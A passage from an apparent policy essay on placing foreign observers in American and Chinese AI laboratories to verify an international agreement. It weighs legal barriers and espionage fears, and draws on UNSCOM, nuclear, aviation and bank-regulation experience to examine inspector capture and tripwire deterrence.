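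Exceptions made this way are easy to withdraw. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be more durable but might not be enough by itself. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the United States internationally without becoming law that its courts can enforce. Congress would probably also have to pass a statute that says what inspectors could see and whom they could tell, and requires companies to admit them.

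The United States passed a statute for chemical weapons inspections, but it only partly overrode export controls. Companies must let inspectors in, but under Commerce Department rules they still can't reveal weapons data without government permission. An AI statute could lift more of these restrictions, but a later Congress could repeal it, even if the treaty remained binding under international law.

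### The American in Hangzhou

An American observer at an AI company in Hangzhou would face similar barriers. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and foreign policy. It also protects "work secrets", which are less important than state secrets but could still cause harm if leaked. The law does not exclude an observer completely, because foreigners can learn state secrets for their work with official approval.

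But the observer might not know beforehand what was secret. When the police investigate a leak, officials from the secrecy administration decide whether the information was a state secret. She could report something that everyone in the office discussed freely and later learn that she had broken the law.

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, also covers documents and data related to national security and interests that are not state secrets. The authorities can stop a suspect from leaving the country. Unlawfully supplying state secrets to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can bring life imprisonment or death.

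China has its own version of a deemed export. Its Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese citizen or company provides a foreigner with controlled items, which can include technical data. A separate list restricts exports of certain AI methods, such as personalised recommendation. A Chinese engineer who explained one of these methods to the American might need a licence.

China has admitted OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants for years, so its secrecy laws do not rule out foreign inspection. The Standing Committee of its legislature can ratify a treaty and amend all of these laws, and it rarely refuses the leadership. China could therefore remove the legal barriers to an American observer faster than the United States could for a Chinese one, but it could reverse the decision just as quickly.

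## Why do security services resist foreign observers?

Even if the United States and China changed all these laws, their security services would probably still advise against admitting each other's observers. They have several objections, and a safeguard that addresses one may not address the others.

### Five objections

The most obvious objection is theft. The Chinese engineer at the American laboratory would have permission to read current logs and code for months, and could ask colleagues about anything she didn't understand. A hacker can steal model weights remotely, but has to get past the laboratory's defences and work out which files matter, while a day visitor sees only what the host has prepared. The engineer would struggle to copy the weights with read-only access on the laboratory's own machines, but she could remember a training method, or tell hackers which servers held the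 weights and who had the passwords.

An observer could also learn how to damage the laboratory. She would see which alarms the staff ignored and how long they took to restart a failed training run, whereas a hacker has to probe for weaknesses and may set off an alarm. Choussat and Khoja make this fear harder to dismiss because they propose sabotaging training runs if inspections break down, and by then the inspectors might have spent years learning how to do it.

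Intelligence officers recruit people who are short of money, angry with their employer or worried about relatives abroad. A hacker might find such people by reading their messages but could not easily befriend them, and a visitor normally has an escort. The foreign engineer, however, would eat lunch with them every day. Regular private meetings with each employee would help her hear from whistleblowers but would also be ideal for recruiting spies. The laboratory's security staff could not tell the two kinds of conversation apart without listening in, which would frighten off the whistleblowers.

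Military work is hard to hide from an observer who is always in the laboratory. A stolen contract might show that a laboratory has a defence customer, but a resident observer could also notice military officers visiting after a crisis abroad.

Finally, someone has to watch the observers. Thirty observers working in pairs, with one escort per pair and two shifts a day, would need about 50 escorts, allowing for weekends and leave. Counter-intelligence officers would also have to check devices and talk to staff, and they may have little time to spare. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

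### American spies among the UN inspectors

The strongest evidence for these fears comes from American spying in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. National governments lent it most of its staff and paid their salaries. In 1991, some American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington until UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, stopped them.

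From 1993 UNSCOM used video cameras to monitor Iraqi weapons sites and research centres, eventually more than 300 of them. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and neither Ekeus nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler, knew.

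The messages generally had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. According to Gellman, American officials had considered the risk that exposure would discredit international arms control. They went ahead because they thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery was unlikely.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about a second operation, Shake the Tree, which intercepted the radio messages Iraqi security services used when they hid things from inspectors. But the same services also guarded Saddam Hussein. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave UNSCOM the parts of the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

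The story came out in stages. In August 1998 Scott Ritter, a former Votkinsk inspector who led UNSCOM's investigations of Iraqi concealment, resigned and publicly accused the Security Council of failing to enforce its own resolutions. Arms Control Today's *UN Fixes Sanctions on Iraq, Seeks Renewed Cooperation* noted that the FBI was reportedly investigating whether he had improperly exchanged intelligence with other countries, which he denied. On 6 January 1999 two American newspapers reported that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets for air strikes the previous month. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed the equipment for Shake the Tree, but said UNSCOM had asked for it. Gellman's article on the hidden antennas followed on 2 March.

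That article relied on anonymous officials and documents, and the White House and State Department would not comment on it directly. Ekeus doubted its account because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and should have found any antennas. If Gellman was right, a host can examine a device repeatedly and still miss what is inside.

Iraq had barred the inspectors before these reports appeared, but the reports supported its long-standing complaint that UNSCOM was a cover for spies. Butler told associates that, if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". He announced in February that he would not seek another term, though he had already been under pressure. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, partly because of the spying allegations, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of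 Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war.

The Chinese engineer could be honest and still carry a laptop that her government had altered. Her hosts would have to worry about what her government might do through her, with or without her knowledge.

### Linwei Ding and the spying on AI companies

The best-known theft from an American AI company involved an employee. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google in California, began copying confidential files to a private account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the 2025 indictment cited more than 1,000 files. They covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model. Ding was also pursuing business in China during this time. According to the prosecutors' account in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he had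 an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China promoting his own AI company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage verdicts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

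Ding's case shows that an insider can copy valuable files for months. It is weaker evidence about foreign observers, because Ding was trusted as an ordinary employee and, as a permanent resident, was not a foreign person under export law. The Chinese engineer's hosts would watch her much more closely.

Recent official warnings mostly concern theft from outside. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably made improper use of distillation (training one model on the answers of a more advanced one). In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. According to the agencies' advisory, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the Chinese government was probably aware of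 it. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that China's embassy in Washington called the accusation an attack on the country's AI industry.

### When no amount of access is right

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fears like these are a main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. It models a bargain between a state that could arm in secret and a rival that wants to stop it. Inspectors need enough access to deter cheating, but they must not learn so much that their government would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. If the access needed to deter cheating would reveal that much, no agreement can work, even though both states would gain from avoiding an arms race.

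In the earlier invented example, the rival accepted 25 because a confrontation would also have left it with 25, and the leader kept 75. Suppose observers inside the leader's laboratories learn enough for the rival to win 10 more in a confrontation. The rival will then want at least 35, leaving the leader with at most 65. This gives the leader more to gain by cheating, so the observers must catch a breach about 58 per cent of the time to deter it, up from 50 per cent.

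If what foreign observers learn is worth 35 to the rival, the rival will want 60 of the 100 at stake, leaving the leader with 40. The leader could get 45 by refusing observers and accepting a confrontation, so it will refuse. It might accept observers with less access, but they might catch too few breaches to deter the leader from committing them.

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however quickly the host could break out. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of a breach at once and could respond as well as it could have without an agreement. Until a breach, both states would save the cost of an arms race. This is encouraging for AI, where a breakout might be fast, but the argument depends on the rival keeping up its own preparations while the agreement lasts.

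Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most sensitive sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. Washington took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

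Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships because these took years to build and spies could easily count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. The head of its navy ministry worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France might then stop believing Britain could help it against Germany.

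During the first talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two governments later agreed to the much narrower checks used at Votkinsk. By then Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals' objections were meant more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

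The Soviet example is also a reason for caution about the theory. Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials believed at the time to judge how dangerous inspections were, and officials who dislike an agreement have a motive to exaggerate the danger. A government considering observers would therefore need to ask its security services exactly what a rival could do with each piece of information.

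The prospects for AI are mixed under this analysis. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a state could do in a small building on almost any military base. Limits on large training runs resemble the ban on producing material, while limits on research resemble the ban on making weapons. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be safer when the sites belong to civilian companies with no role in national security. That would make American laboratories safer to inspect, though less so those that work for the armed forces.

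AI may be a harder case than the one in the inspection model. In that model, a host can take away inspectors' military advantage by ending their access. An AI laboratory could expel a Chinese engineer, but she would still remember its training methods.

### Do AI secrets leak anyway?

In reply to the security services, Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors would give away little because AI secrets are already easy to steal. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and describe breakthroughs on company Slack. A foreign state could also bribe or threaten an employee, or hide spyware in the equipment a laboratory buys. They expect that any country that raced ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival.

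They are probably right about many general ideas. But a company that receives an idea still needs the chips, data and engineers to make it work, while a thief who copies the weights can run the finished model immediately.

The distillation campaigns suggest that weights are much harder to get. Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They would have had little reason to do this if they could have copied the weights.

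Leaks are also patchy. Outside tests in August 2026 did not detect the speed-up that METR later found inside Anthropic, although someone there could have leaked it. If a laboratory finds one important method a month and a spy steals its files once a year, the spy's knowledge is on average about six months out of date. An observer who reported every week could keep her government almost fully up to date and tell it which of the ideas in those files had failed.

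The reply also partly undermines the case for observers. If Beijing could already see everything inside American laboratories, it could check their promises without sending anyone. Observers would still have some value, because a government can cite their findings openly without exposing a spy. But Choussat and Khoja cannot assume that spies see nearly everything when they estimate the harm from observers, and then assume the opposite when they estimate the benefit.

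### What Beijing might fear

There is little public evidence of how Chinese security services view resident observers, but they have at least as much reason to worry. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a state that controls its press and keeps more of its affairs secret, because inspectors can learn more that is not already known outside the country.

An American engineer in Hangzhou might see how many advanced chips a company has and who supplied them. Washington could use this information to tighten its export controls. If the company had few chips, China might fear exposing a weakness, as Britain did in the 1930s. The engineer might also learn from the company's logs whether it has distilled American models, a practice for which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions. If the laboratory also built tools for censorship or police surveillance, the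 engineer could learn how the government controls its population.

Chinese officials could also point to UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection mission in Iraq. American intelligence used its inspectors to study Saddam's bodyguards, so an American promise that the engineer would report only on AI limits would be hard to believe.

### Could safeguards satisfy both sides?

UNSCOM's successor tried to keep national intelligence services at a distance. Under its organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), most of its staff were UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. Governments could give the commission intelligence but could not expect any in return. For AI, the two states could similarly hire engineers from third countries such as Brazil or Switzerland. Neither would then have its rival's employees in its laboratories, though either might still suspect that the other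 had recruited some of the engineers as spies. Few people outside the leading AI countries have trained a frontier model, so these engineers might also miss more than the rival's engineers would. Coe and Vaynman add that a state may doubt whether a neutral inspector would report cheating.

A sealed workroom would protect better against theft. The engineer could read logs and code on the laboratory's machines, in a room with no phones or outside connection, and leave her notes there. She would find it very hard to copy model weights and would have fewer chances to recruit staff. But the main advantage of being resident is seeing the laboratory's daily life, and she would see less of it. The host could also monitor what she searched for.

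Any equipment the observer needed would require its own safeguard. Her government could supply ten identical devices, and the host could choose one at random for use and take the others apart. If the supplier had altered five, the host would take apart at least four of them. If the supplier had altered only one, the host would have a one-in-ten chance of choosing it for use. The host would still have to recognise the alteration, which Iraq's technicians apparently failed to do.

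The two governments could limit an observer's reports to agreed questions, such as the number of large training runs that month, but she could still talk freely once she went home. In January 1999 a senior American official insisted that the Americans on UNSCOM's teams had not reported separately to Washington while they served, but he said that "afterwards, of course," the government debriefed them.

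## Do resident overseers come to side with those they oversee?

Security services worry that a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory would stay too loyal to Beijing. Beijing might worry instead that, after three years of eating lunch with her hosts, she would start to see things their way.

Scholars of regulation call an overseer's drift toward the side of those she oversees "capture". She has a material interest in pleasing the host if the host pays her, might hire her later or can damage her career. She may also depend on the people who run the site for most of what she knows about it. And daily familiarity can make her reluctant to embarrass people she likes, or make their bad habits seem normal. These problems need different remedies, since paying her from outside, for example, would not help her understand a mislabelled log.

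The best evidence comes from domestic regulators, which have relied on people inside nuclear plants, an aircraft manufacturer and banks. Some of these overseers gave way to the companies they oversaw, but their lack of knowledge and weak support from the regulators did at least as much damage as friendship with company staff.

### Living beside a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees safety at American nuclear plants. Its inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the sites, according to a summary of *Is It Working* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. In 1974 the NRC's predecessor began a trial in which two inspectors lived near the reactors and covered four sites between them. The NRC adopted the practice in 1977 and sent out 20 resident inspectors the next year. It placed them faster after the partial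 meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and every operating plant had them by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

The NRC stationed resident inspectors at plants to learn more about conditions at each one, check the staff's work for itself and respond better to accidents. The residents read the control room's logs, watch repairs and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as a regular employee, forbid the staff to warn each other that an inspector is coming, and require the plant to provide an office where nobody can see or overhear the inspectors. METR has similarly broad access at Anthropic, but by invitation rather than by law.

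The original plan put one inspector at each site. An early NRC paper warned that a lone inspector might lose objectivity and called a second inspector the best way to reduce the risk. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), plants with one or two reactors now have two residents, and plants with three reactors have three. Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, at weekends or on holidays, at times the plant cannot predict.

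Residents usually live in the same towns as the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any earlier relationships. They also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and their managers assess their objectivity annually. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism. Managers ask the plant's executives for their views when they assess it. This can expose an inspector who bullies people, but it also gives the executives a chance to complain about one who is merely strict.

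### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which plants add to the cooling water to control the reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten into the steel. The hole was about four inches by five, and six inches deep, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Only a stainless steel liner less than half an inch thick held back the hot, pressurised water.

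An NRC team found that signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998. The plant had two residents when it shut down for refuelling in the spring of 2000 (NRC 2000). One of them was shown a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid, which GAO (2004) reproduces. GAO found that the residents also knew about air filters clogged with boric acid. They did not realise what these signs could mean, and did not fully share them with colleagues who might have. NRC staff told GAO that the agency would have done little anyway, because it did not consider this kind of corrosion an urgent danger. The NRC had consistently rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer.

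The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that headquarters had not told the regional offices about requirements it had placed on plants after earlier safety warnings. The Inspector General agreed that the episode was a failure of the institution as well as of inspection. The NRC's own task force concluded that the damage was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the task force blamed FirstEnergy, the nuclear industry, and the NRC, which had failed to put together information it already had. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations.

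The residents also depended on an owner that misled them. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and paid $28 million to avoid a trial.

The clearest sign of sympathy with FirstEnergy came from officials who did not live near the plant. In late 2001 NRC headquarters drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection, but then let the plant run until February 2002. The inspector general concluded that headquarters had decided this largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, though the NRC's chairman disputed this.

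Moving the Chinese engineer out of the laboratory would therefore not solve the problem that Davis-Besse exposed. She might report an odd gap in a computing log to an official in Beijing who did not know why it mattered. Her government would need specialists at home who could compare her reports with those from other laboratories and were willing to act on them.

### Longer postings and fewer inspections

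The NRC once moved its resident inspectors to new assignments after five years. The NRC (1997) said this appeared to have helped keep them objective, but it was already planning to try seven years. The limit was still seven in December 2022, and the manual in force since July 2026 allows ten. The NRC made the same change for inspectors at nuclear fuel plants in June 2026 (NRC, *Change Notice 26-028*, 2026). A reactor inspector who leaves a site normally cannot return as its resident, and exceptions require at least four years of other assignments.

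On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections produced very few findings. Each plant keeps its two residents, who will take over some of the work of visiting teams. The NRC will do more inspections remotely and record fewer findings of very low safety significance.

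Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), worries about political influence on the agency. In Nilsen (2026), *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, she points to Japan's Fukushima disaster, which followed years of collusion between the government and the plant's operator, including self-inspections that overlooked safety problems. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September questioned whether the NRC had properly considered the combined effect of its reforms on independent oversight.

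It is too early to know whether the changes have made plants less safe. But they weaken two protections against capture, because residents can stay longer and will see fewer visiting colleagues who might question what the residents now regard as normal. The NRC also tells inspectors to leave most tracking of minor problems to the plant. At Davis-Besse, some early signs of corrosion would have been easy to dismiss as minor.

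### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes much further than the NRC and lets manufacturers' own employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, because it does not have enough engineers to check everything. A company such as Boeing first submits plans for showing that the aircraft meets each safety rule. The FAA decides which approvals to keep for itself, and authorised Boeing employees check the evidence for the rest and sign for the FAA.

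Before 2009 the FAA appointed these engineers individually, and they reported to it directly. It then authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing's managers began choosing and supervising the engineers. When the FAA was reviewing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to this system, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. The FAA delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing at first, and around nine in ten by the end.

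The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software more than four times as powerful, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

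An international review in 2019, whose members included China's aviation regulator, found that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. The review also found signs that Boeing's authorised engineers faced undue pressure. In September 2020, investigators for the House transportation committee published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39 per cent had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also documented cases in which authorised employees had failed to tell the FAA about safety concerns, and others in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

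Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve each employee of a large manufacturer who acts on the agency's behalf, and to give those employees FAA advisers. It also bans managers from interfering with the employees' work and requires the FAA to review the riskiest assumptions in a new design before delegating approval.

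The reforms helped but did not remove the overseers' financial dependence on Boeing. An expert panel created under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the system and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still punish an employee through pay or by moving them up the list for layoffs. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025. That September it began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some individual MAX and 787 aircraft again, in alternate weeks with the FAA.

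An AI agreement could have the same weakness if inspectors relied on the company's own AI agents, rather than its employees, to search its records.

### A bank examiner and her recordings

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that Anthropic's comparison of its evaluators to bank examiners works against the company, because large banks are overseen by teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Even those teams may not be independent enough.

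In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many large banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why it had missed the problems behind the financial crisis. He found a culture that discouraged disagreement and was too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed said that within three weeks of starting the job they had seen supervisors begin to side with the banks.

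Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs from inside. She concluded that Goldman lacked the firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that the Fed's guidance called for. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and fired her in May 2012 because she refused.

She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them. In one recording, a senior supervisor calls a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". After the examiners meet Goldman to discuss it, one of them worries that too much criticism might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. The New York Fed could demand documents from Goldman, but its examiners still felt they needed the bank's goodwill.

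The Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance. Goldman said it did have a policy on conflicts of interest. The public has heard only a small part of the recordings and cannot judge her work as a whole. But the conversation about Santander was recorded, so it does not depend on her account, and it fits what Beim found two years before she arrived.

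Segarra sued, and a judge dismissed the case in 2014. The law protected examiners who reported a possible violation of a law or regulation, and the judge ruled that the guidance she had relied on was only advisory.

Later employment can also compromise an examiner. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had moved to Goldman obtained confidential documents from a colleague still at the Fed. Goldman fired him and later paid about $86 million in penalties to New York State and the Federal Reserve. American law makes some senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined, but AI engineers earn so much more than inspectors that many inspectors would probably wait out such a ban.

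### When the overseer is foreign

The Chinese engineer would probably be harder to tempt with a job, because she would have to give up her career at home and perhaps her country. But the United States could delay renewing her visa or export licence if she asked awkward questions. And the longer she spent watching research without doing any, the more she would need the laboratory's staff to explain it.

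A Chinese inspector's nationality would also make it harder for her to get to know people. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that independent evaluators are useful partly because they already understand how laboratory staff talk and can tell when staff are joking. He expects that a laboratory's Slack channel would go quiet if American intelligence officials joined it. Staff would be even more careful around her. The few who did talk to her might become both her best sources and the people she least wanted to get into trouble.

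Her own government might also put pressure on her. If Beijing would punish her 50 times as severely for missing a breach as for raising a false alarm, she should protect herself by reporting anything with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being a breach. If Beijing were instead negotiating a trade deal and would punish a false alarm three times as severely as a missed breach, she should stay silent unless she is more than 75 per cent sure. A change in Beijing's priorities could therefore change her reports completely, even if nothing changed at the laboratory.

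Governments have ignored unwelcome reports from their own inspectors. After the First World War, Allied officers lived in Germany to check that it was disarming, and they reported many violations. By the mid-1920s Britain wanted better relations with Germany, and the Allies withdrew the officers in January 1927, before important questions were settled.

### Remedies

Rotation limits observers' familiarity with their hosts, but it also reduces their expertise. If an observer needs six months to learn how a laboratory works, that takes up a quarter of a two-year posting but only 5 per cent of a ten-year one. If capture can set in within three weeks, no practical posting is short enough to prevent it. Moving her to another laboratory in the same country every two or three years would be better, because she would keep most of what she has learned. She could also spend a week each year at another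 laboratory, as NRC residents do at another plant, and so see which of her hosts' habits are unusual.

Paying overseers from outside the laboratory removes the most direct pressure on them. Nuclear plants pay fees to the NRC but do not set the inspectors' salaries, whereas Boeing could decide the pay of the engineers who approved its designs. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture raise a similar concern. But if Beijing paid the Chinese engineer, she would face the same pressure from her own government. A joint fund could give her a fixed contract that neither government could shorten because of what she found. Neither arrangement would make her less dependent on the laboratory for information.

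Posting observers in pairs could make silence less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two observers has a 20 per cent chance of keeping quiet about a breach both have seen. If they decide independently, both will keep quiet only 4 per cent of the time. But the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had two resident inspectors, and a pair who lack the same knowledge or believe the same false record can easily make the same mistake.

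The two observers could also come from different countries, such as China and Switzerland. A Swiss colleague could dispute an exaggerated report, and Beijing would still have someone it trusted in the laboratory. The 1953 Korean armistice set up a similarly mixed commission, in which Swiss and Swedish inspectors served alongside Polish and Czechoslovak ones, whose governments were allied with the North. The Swiss and Swedes complained that their colleagues obstructed inspections in the North, and the American-led command stopped inspections in the South in 1956. Observers in an AI laboratory should be able to report separately, so that neither can block the other.

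A protected right to report would need to be broader than the law that failed to protect Segarra, because an observer may worry about something that breaks no written rule, especially when research moves faster than the rules. The agreement could protect any honest professional judgement and let her superiors add comments to her report but not change it. The report could go to her government and a joint technical body at the same time, which would make it harder for Beijing to suppress.

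Leicht thinks compulsory access would also help evaluators stand up to their hosts, because laboratories could no longer choose whether to let them in. But he expects some risk of social capture to remain even if evaluators are rotated, so someone would have to oversee them too.

An observer whose own government wanted her to lie would be the hardest to protect. The United States could offer her asylum, but Beijing would then have reason to suspect that any report favourable to the Americans was her way of earning it.

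## Can observers deter as a tripwire or as hostages?

An observer who serves as a tripwire deters the leading state only if it expects somebody to respond to her expulsion.

### Seven thousand soldiers in Berlin

A threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and during the Cold War Moscow had reason to doubt that the United States would fight a nuclear war over a foreign city. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) noted that a government could commit itself to a threat by stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path.

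His best-known example was West Berlin, a Western outpost deep inside communist East Germany. Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the United States kept troops there so that any Soviet move against the city would have to harm Americans. He asked what 7,000 American soldiers could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would leave Washington no graceful way to stay out of the war.

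The political scientists Reiter and Poast (2021) quote this passage in *The Truth About Tripwires* and argue that it is mostly wrong. They define a tripwire force as one too small to stop or seriously slow an attack. Soviet and East German archives, opened since Schelling wrote, contain no plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency. In 1961 the communist governments were discussing how to stop people leaving East Germany and whether they could deter NATO from reacting. The garrison may therefore have had no attack to deter. Schelling's defenders could reply that a good enough tripwire would have kept anyone from making such plans, but the archives cannot prove that either.

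Korea is better evidence, because there the size of the American force changed. In March 1949 North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin refused, partly because Kim told him that up to 20,000 American troops were there. A year later only a few hundred remained, and in April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion. He still worried about the Americans, so he insisted on winning before they could send more troops. The United States did send an army, so Stalin had misjudged its response, but the tripwire had already failed to deter him.

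Reiter and Poast call this kind of attack a fait accompli, a conquest that the attacker completes before help can arrive. They don't claim that the American withdrawal alone caused the Korean War. They also argue that a large British force in Belgium could have deterred Germany in 1914, but that a token force could not have, because German generals already expected Britain to fight and thought its army would come too late. This second argument is more speculative, since Britain had stationed no troops in Belgium.

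Other researchers disagree with Reiter and Poast from opposite directions. The Stimson Center's *Fast Deployments Deter Better Than Bases* cites research finding that permanent deployments do little to deter aggression, which counts against Reiter and Poast's view that larger forces work. Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, thinks that even a small force can deter a conventional war if the country that sent it can also send enough reinforcements afterwards. He argues that killing any country's soldiers arouses nationalism there, and that attackers know to expect this. He found that a tripwire failed in Cyprus, which Turkey invaded in 1974, because the state behind it could not send enough reinforcements.

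Slack therefore agrees with Reiter and Poast that a tripwire is of little use without the means to respond. This is a problem for observers in AI laboratories, because a breakout is a fait accompli. If the United States expelled the Chinese engineer and gained a decisive advantage a month later, what Beijing could do in that month would matter much more than its anger.

### Would the public demand a response?

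Schelling's argument also assumes that a government cannot ignore the deaths of its own people. Reiter and Poast give several cases in which the American government did not escalate after Americans were killed. The United States withdrew from Beirut after the killing of American peacekeepers in 1983, and from Somalia after the deaths in Mogadishu in 1993. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent.

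Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, also political scientists, tested the idea on 1,200 people recruited online. They describe the experiment in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). Each person read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and said whether the United States should intervene. The researchers randomly varied 15 details to estimate the effect of each.

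| Detail in the scenario | Effect on support for intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the victim country, compared with none | About +3 percentage points |
| Tens of thousands of American troops, compared with none | About +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | About +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | About +5 |
| Intervention would probably fail, compared with almost certain success | About −15 |
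| More than 10,000 American casualties expected, compared with several hundred | About −17 |

Nobody had yet attacked the American troops in these scenarios, but Musgrave and Ward tested attacks in later experiments. Their *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports that attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and that a desire for revenge explained the rise better than concern for America's reputation did. Their *The tripwire effect* (2023) concludes that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

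Some experiments find that deaths affect public opinion. Reiter and Poast cite one by Michael Tomz, in which a president threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. People disapproved of him more if the invader had killed 20 Americans, but people can disapprove of a president without wanting a war. All these surveys also used imaginary crises, and none measured Chinese opinion about the expulsion of an engineer. In a real crisis, a leader could stir up public anger or calm it.

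### How likely must a response be?

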